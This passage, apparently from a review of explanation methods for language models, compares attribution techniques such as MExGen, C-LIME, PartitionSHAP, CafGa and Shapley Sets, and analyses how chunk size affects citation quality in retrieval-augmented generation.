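All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. But PartitionSHAP divides the text differently and removes larger parts of it at once, so the gap can't be credited to the coarse-to-fine search. In one comparison, on DistilBART, C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and the same number of calls, which is evidence for removing only a few units at a time. The table doesn't show how much splitting sentences into smaller units adds to sentence scores alone.

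MExGen also did better than the models' own rankings of the same units. On CNN/Daily Mail, its C-LIME method scored 17.3 for a Granite model, against 7.1 for the model's own ranking, with log-probabilities as the measure. For DeepSeek-V3, with text similarity as the measure, the gap was much smaller, at 14.1 to 13.5.

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners didn't judge C-LIME and PartitionSHAP significantly differently, although C-LIME had scored 13.6 and PartitionSHAP 9.4 on the same model and dataset. Participants also compared highlights on whole sentences with a mixed version that split only the top sentences into phrases. They preferred the mixed version 56% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from chance.

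### Evidence that a coarse pass misses

A coarse-to-fine search scores whole sentences first, then scores tokens only in the highest-scoring sentences, so it misses important tokens in sentences that score low. Suppose a model summarizes a 20-sentence article as "The bridge closed on Monday", and two sentences far apart both report the closure. Removing either one leaves the other to support the summary, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, and the search examines the tokens of other sentences instead.

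Other scoring rules can avoid this if they remove both copies together. To compare them, suppose the output score falls by 1 if every report of the closure is missing and by 0.2 if a sentence about traffic is missing. The table, derived here, shows the score each rule gives to each copy. It assumes 20 sentences and enough samples that noise doesn't matter.

| Scoring rule | Two copies | Four copies |
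|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| C-LIME, up to three sentences removed | 0.07 | 0 |
| L-SHAP, two neighbors on each side, up to three sentences removed | 0.25 if the copies are within two sentences of each other, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate fitted to random removal of half the sentences | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The traffic sentence scores about 0.2 under every rule. C-LIME ranks it above both reports of the closure because only 1.6% of the ways to remove three sentences out of 20 remove both reports. At the threshold for the small summarizer, C-LIME would divide the traffic sentence into smaller units but leave both reports whole. With four reports of the closure, only the Shapley value still ranks the closure first.

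The better rules need more model calls. Leave-one-out takes 20 calls for this article, C-LIME takes 200, and a Shapley estimate from 100 random orders takes 2,000. Removing half the sentences at random can take far fewer calls than that, but it tests the model on texts very unlike the original, so MExGen limits how many units it removes at once.

Even Shapley values can miss a fact if the text repeats it often enough. TextGenSHAP counts how often adding a document changes the generated answer, so m documents with the same decisive fact each get a share of about 1/m. Enouen and colleagues tried thresholds of 10% and 30% for opening a document. Four copies would get about 25% each, so the 30% threshold would exclude them all.

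A check that takes less compute is to show the model each sentence alone, which adds 20 calls. Every copy then gets full credit, however many there are. But this misses evidence that needs two sentences, such as the fraud message. If the output needs a third sentence plus either copy, leave-one-out and this check both give the copies zero credit.

No sentence-level rule helps when a sentence contains strong phrases that cancel, as in "The acting is superb but the plot is hopeless", because the sentence gets a low score and the search doesn't split it further. In a later paper about a different tool, *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) likewise point out that MExGen can miss important parts of groups that don't get the highest score.

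The MExGen results don't show how common these failures are. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, C-LIME and L-SHAP beat leave-one-out by only 0.3 to 2.5 points. Either repeated evidence rarely mattered in those texts, or C-LIME and L-SHAP also missed it because they remove so few sentences together. For the larger models, all three versions used leave-one-out in the first pass, so comparing them can't show what that pass missed.

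### Units that suit the reader

CafGa lets users start with words, sentences or paragraphs as the units and then mark any phrase they want scored separately. It estimates a Shapley value for each unit by removing units at random, asking the model for ten responses each time, and counting how many still give the original answer.

In Boyle and colleagues' main example, GPT-4o-mini declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't like raw meat. Sentence scores highlighted the restaurant's specialty, steak tartare, and the customer's preference. To check whether the answer also depended on tartare being the only dish, the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish" and ran the tool again. These phrases got high scores, and the explanation's score on a deletion-based test rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

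Some of that rise is expected, because smaller units let a ranking remove the decisive words without removing the rest of the sentence. The test counts the words removed, not the units, so large units don't gain an automatic advantage. But users see the test result while they are choosing spans, so they can keep adjusting the units until the score improves.

Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four others with machine-learning experience compared them with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The judges found CafGa's explanation most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. CafGa's lead was largest on questions that combine several facts, where judges chose it 75% of the time. With so few people, the percentages are rough, and they measure helpfulness, not faithfulness. A user who separates only the phrases that look important may also miss unexpected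 evidence inside a larger unit.

### Units that suit the model

*Why Groups Matter* makes a theoretical case for scoring some inputs together, using examples from finance. One of its models estimates the risk that a borrower will default:

risk = σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. We can read x₁ as the number of payments less than three months late, x₂ as the number more than three months late, and x₃ as something that lowers the risk. Suppose a borrower has three late payments of each kind, and x₃ is 2. If the three shorter delays become longer ones, the borrower's payment record is worse. Yet the summed Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ fall from 1.25 to 1.00, and their summed integrated gradients fall from 1.80 to 1.50.

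Scoring the two kinds of late payment as one unit gives 1.00 both times. This score can't fall when the record gets worse, because it compares the output with and without the whole record, and a worse record can only raise the first output and doesn't affect the second. The separate Shapley values also depend on what each kind of late payment adds when the other is missing, and some of those amounts shrink as the record gets worse.

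The way a model's designers record the inputs can also change a summed score, as with the make of a car. A lender can count short and long delays separately, or count all delays and then the long ones. The summed Shapley value for late payments is about 1/2 with one method of counting and 2/3 with the other, although the model gives the same output. A score computed directly for the group is the same with both. Tokenizers create a similar problem for text because they split words differently.

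It is unclear how far this argument applies to language. Adding a criticism to a review can make it sound sarcastic and raise its predicted rating, so a harsher sentence need not get a higher score for "negative". *Why Groups Matter* also concedes that the usual general axioms may be enough for language models. It groups late payments together using financial knowledge, but two readers could reasonably group the words of a review differently.

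*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) derives the groups from the model instead. It puts inputs that interact in the same group and separates those whose effects simply add up. It finds the groups by repeatedly splitting the inputs, so the number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. Each group then gets a single score for its combined effect. Because the groups do not interact, each group's effect is the same whatever else is present, and there is no joint effect to divide between groups.

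In the fraud message, this would put "wire", "money" and "today" in one group with a score of 1. That describes the filter better than any pair of sentence scores, because the words affect its output only in combination. But the group crosses a sentence boundary, which can make explanations of longer texts hard to read.

Groups can also become too large to be useful. If "a" interacts with "b" and "b" interacts with "c", all three must be in the same group, even if "a" and "c" never affect each other. In a language model, most words probably interact at least slightly with some other word, so a strict test could put the whole text in one group. Ignoring interactions below some threshold would prevent this, but the choice of threshold would then determine the units.

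### How much text a citation should cover

A citation has to contain enough text to support a statement, whether or not that text influenced the model. In the citation study by Wang and colleagues, two Llama models and two GPT-OSS models, ranging from 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered 585 queries from complete source documents. The models wrote a total of 60,976 statements, with the documents divided into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences.

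Wang and colleagues grouped the statements by the number of sentences cited, such as 4 to 7 or 8 to 15, to match the amount of cited text. Their main analysis has four such groups for each of four models, or 16 settings. Citation quality is an average of precision (the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant) and recall (whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement) that is high only if both are high.

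In all 16 settings, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest one available. It was four or eight sentences in 12 settings and 16 or 32 in the other four. Moving from the smallest size to the best raised citation quality by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The smallest size was a single sentence in only eight settings, because the models rarely cited 16 or more sentences one at a time. The median gain in those eight was about 50%.

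Moving from single sentences to the chunk size with the best citations changed answer correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%, depending on the model. Changing the chunk size can therefore improve citations without making the answers much worse.

The best chunk size also depended on the task. When Llama-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, chunks of 16 were best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence runs over long passages. Chunks of four were best for questions that combine facts from different articles, because larger chunks would have added unrelated text around each fact.

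Choosing the best size after seeing the results exaggerates what a developer could gain. Wang and colleagues therefore also chose one size for each dataset using half the queries and tested it on the other half. Citation quality was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. But they didn't control for the amount of text cited in this test, so some of the gain may have come from citing more.

### Does the scoring favor large chunks?

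The built-in advantage that large chunks have on precision, mentioned earlier, could be substantial. When GPT-OSS-120B cited 16 to 31 sentences in chunks of two, 31% of the chunks were relevant. If we joined eight such chunks at random, the probability that at least one was relevant would be

1 − 0.69⁸ = 95%

The model's actual precision with chunks of 16 was 85%. Relevant sentences tend to be close together, so joining neighboring chunks would help less than this calculation suggests. Even so, the scoring rule could explain much of the improvement in precision.

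Wang and colleagues reply by pointing to recall, which doesn't have this bias. Recall peaked below the largest available chunk size in 15 of the 16 settings, and in 14 it fell at the last increase in size. A lenient measure of precision can't make recall fall, so the harm from very large chunks appears to be real.

That reply doesn't settle how much medium chunks help. Overall citation quality was highest at the largest available size in nine settings, but recall was highest there in only one, so precision must have raised the best size in at least eight. The peak at four to eight sentences is also partly due to a limit in half the settings, where a statement could cite at most 15 sentences and so couldn't cite a chunk of 16.

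They also argue that the low precision of single-sentence citations suggests that a model works with more than one sentence at a time, because it could cite only the most relevant sentence but usually adds others. This may be true, but precision would be higher if the model cited the same sentences as one chunk.

Comparing chunk sizes at similar amounts of cited text may also be unfair to small chunks. For Llama-70B, 1,077 statements cited 8 to 15 sentences when the chunks had eight sentences, and each of these cited exactly one chunk. With single-sentence chunks, only 339 statements fell in that range, and for each one the model had to pick at least eight separate sentences. Those statements may have been unusually difficult, which would make small chunks look worse than they are.

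Chunk size can still change which model scores best. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.536 with chunks of two, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.398 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.393. With chunks of four, Llama-70B scored 0.677 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.694, both ahead of Llama-8B at 0.547. A benchmark that fixes the size of a citation may therefore favor models that do better at that size.

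### Citations smaller than a sentence

A single sentence can be too small to support a statement and still contain mostly irrelevant words. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model correctly answered a question about a man called Alberic III but cited only the sentence that named him. A nearby sentence described the relationship in question. Citing a chunk that includes both sentences solves this. Citing only the name and a few words from the nearby sentence would also solve it, with less to read.

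Guo Chen, Qiuyuan Li and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of citation in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They aim to leave out the irrelevant parts of long sentences while including the context a reader needs to check the claim. Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't count against this approach, because it tested only runs of consecutive whole sentences.

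The statement can also be divided. If a chatbot writes "The bridge closed on Monday and will cost $3 million to repair", one source may support the date and another the cost. If both citations come at the end, the reader has to work out which source supports which part. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, study citations placed within the sentence, next to the part they support.

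An explanation could also show a whole paragraph with the decisive phrases highlighted, which could make large chunks easier to search without removing their context. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with chunks of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They describe this as an impression and didn't measure how quickly or accurately people could check citations of different sizes.
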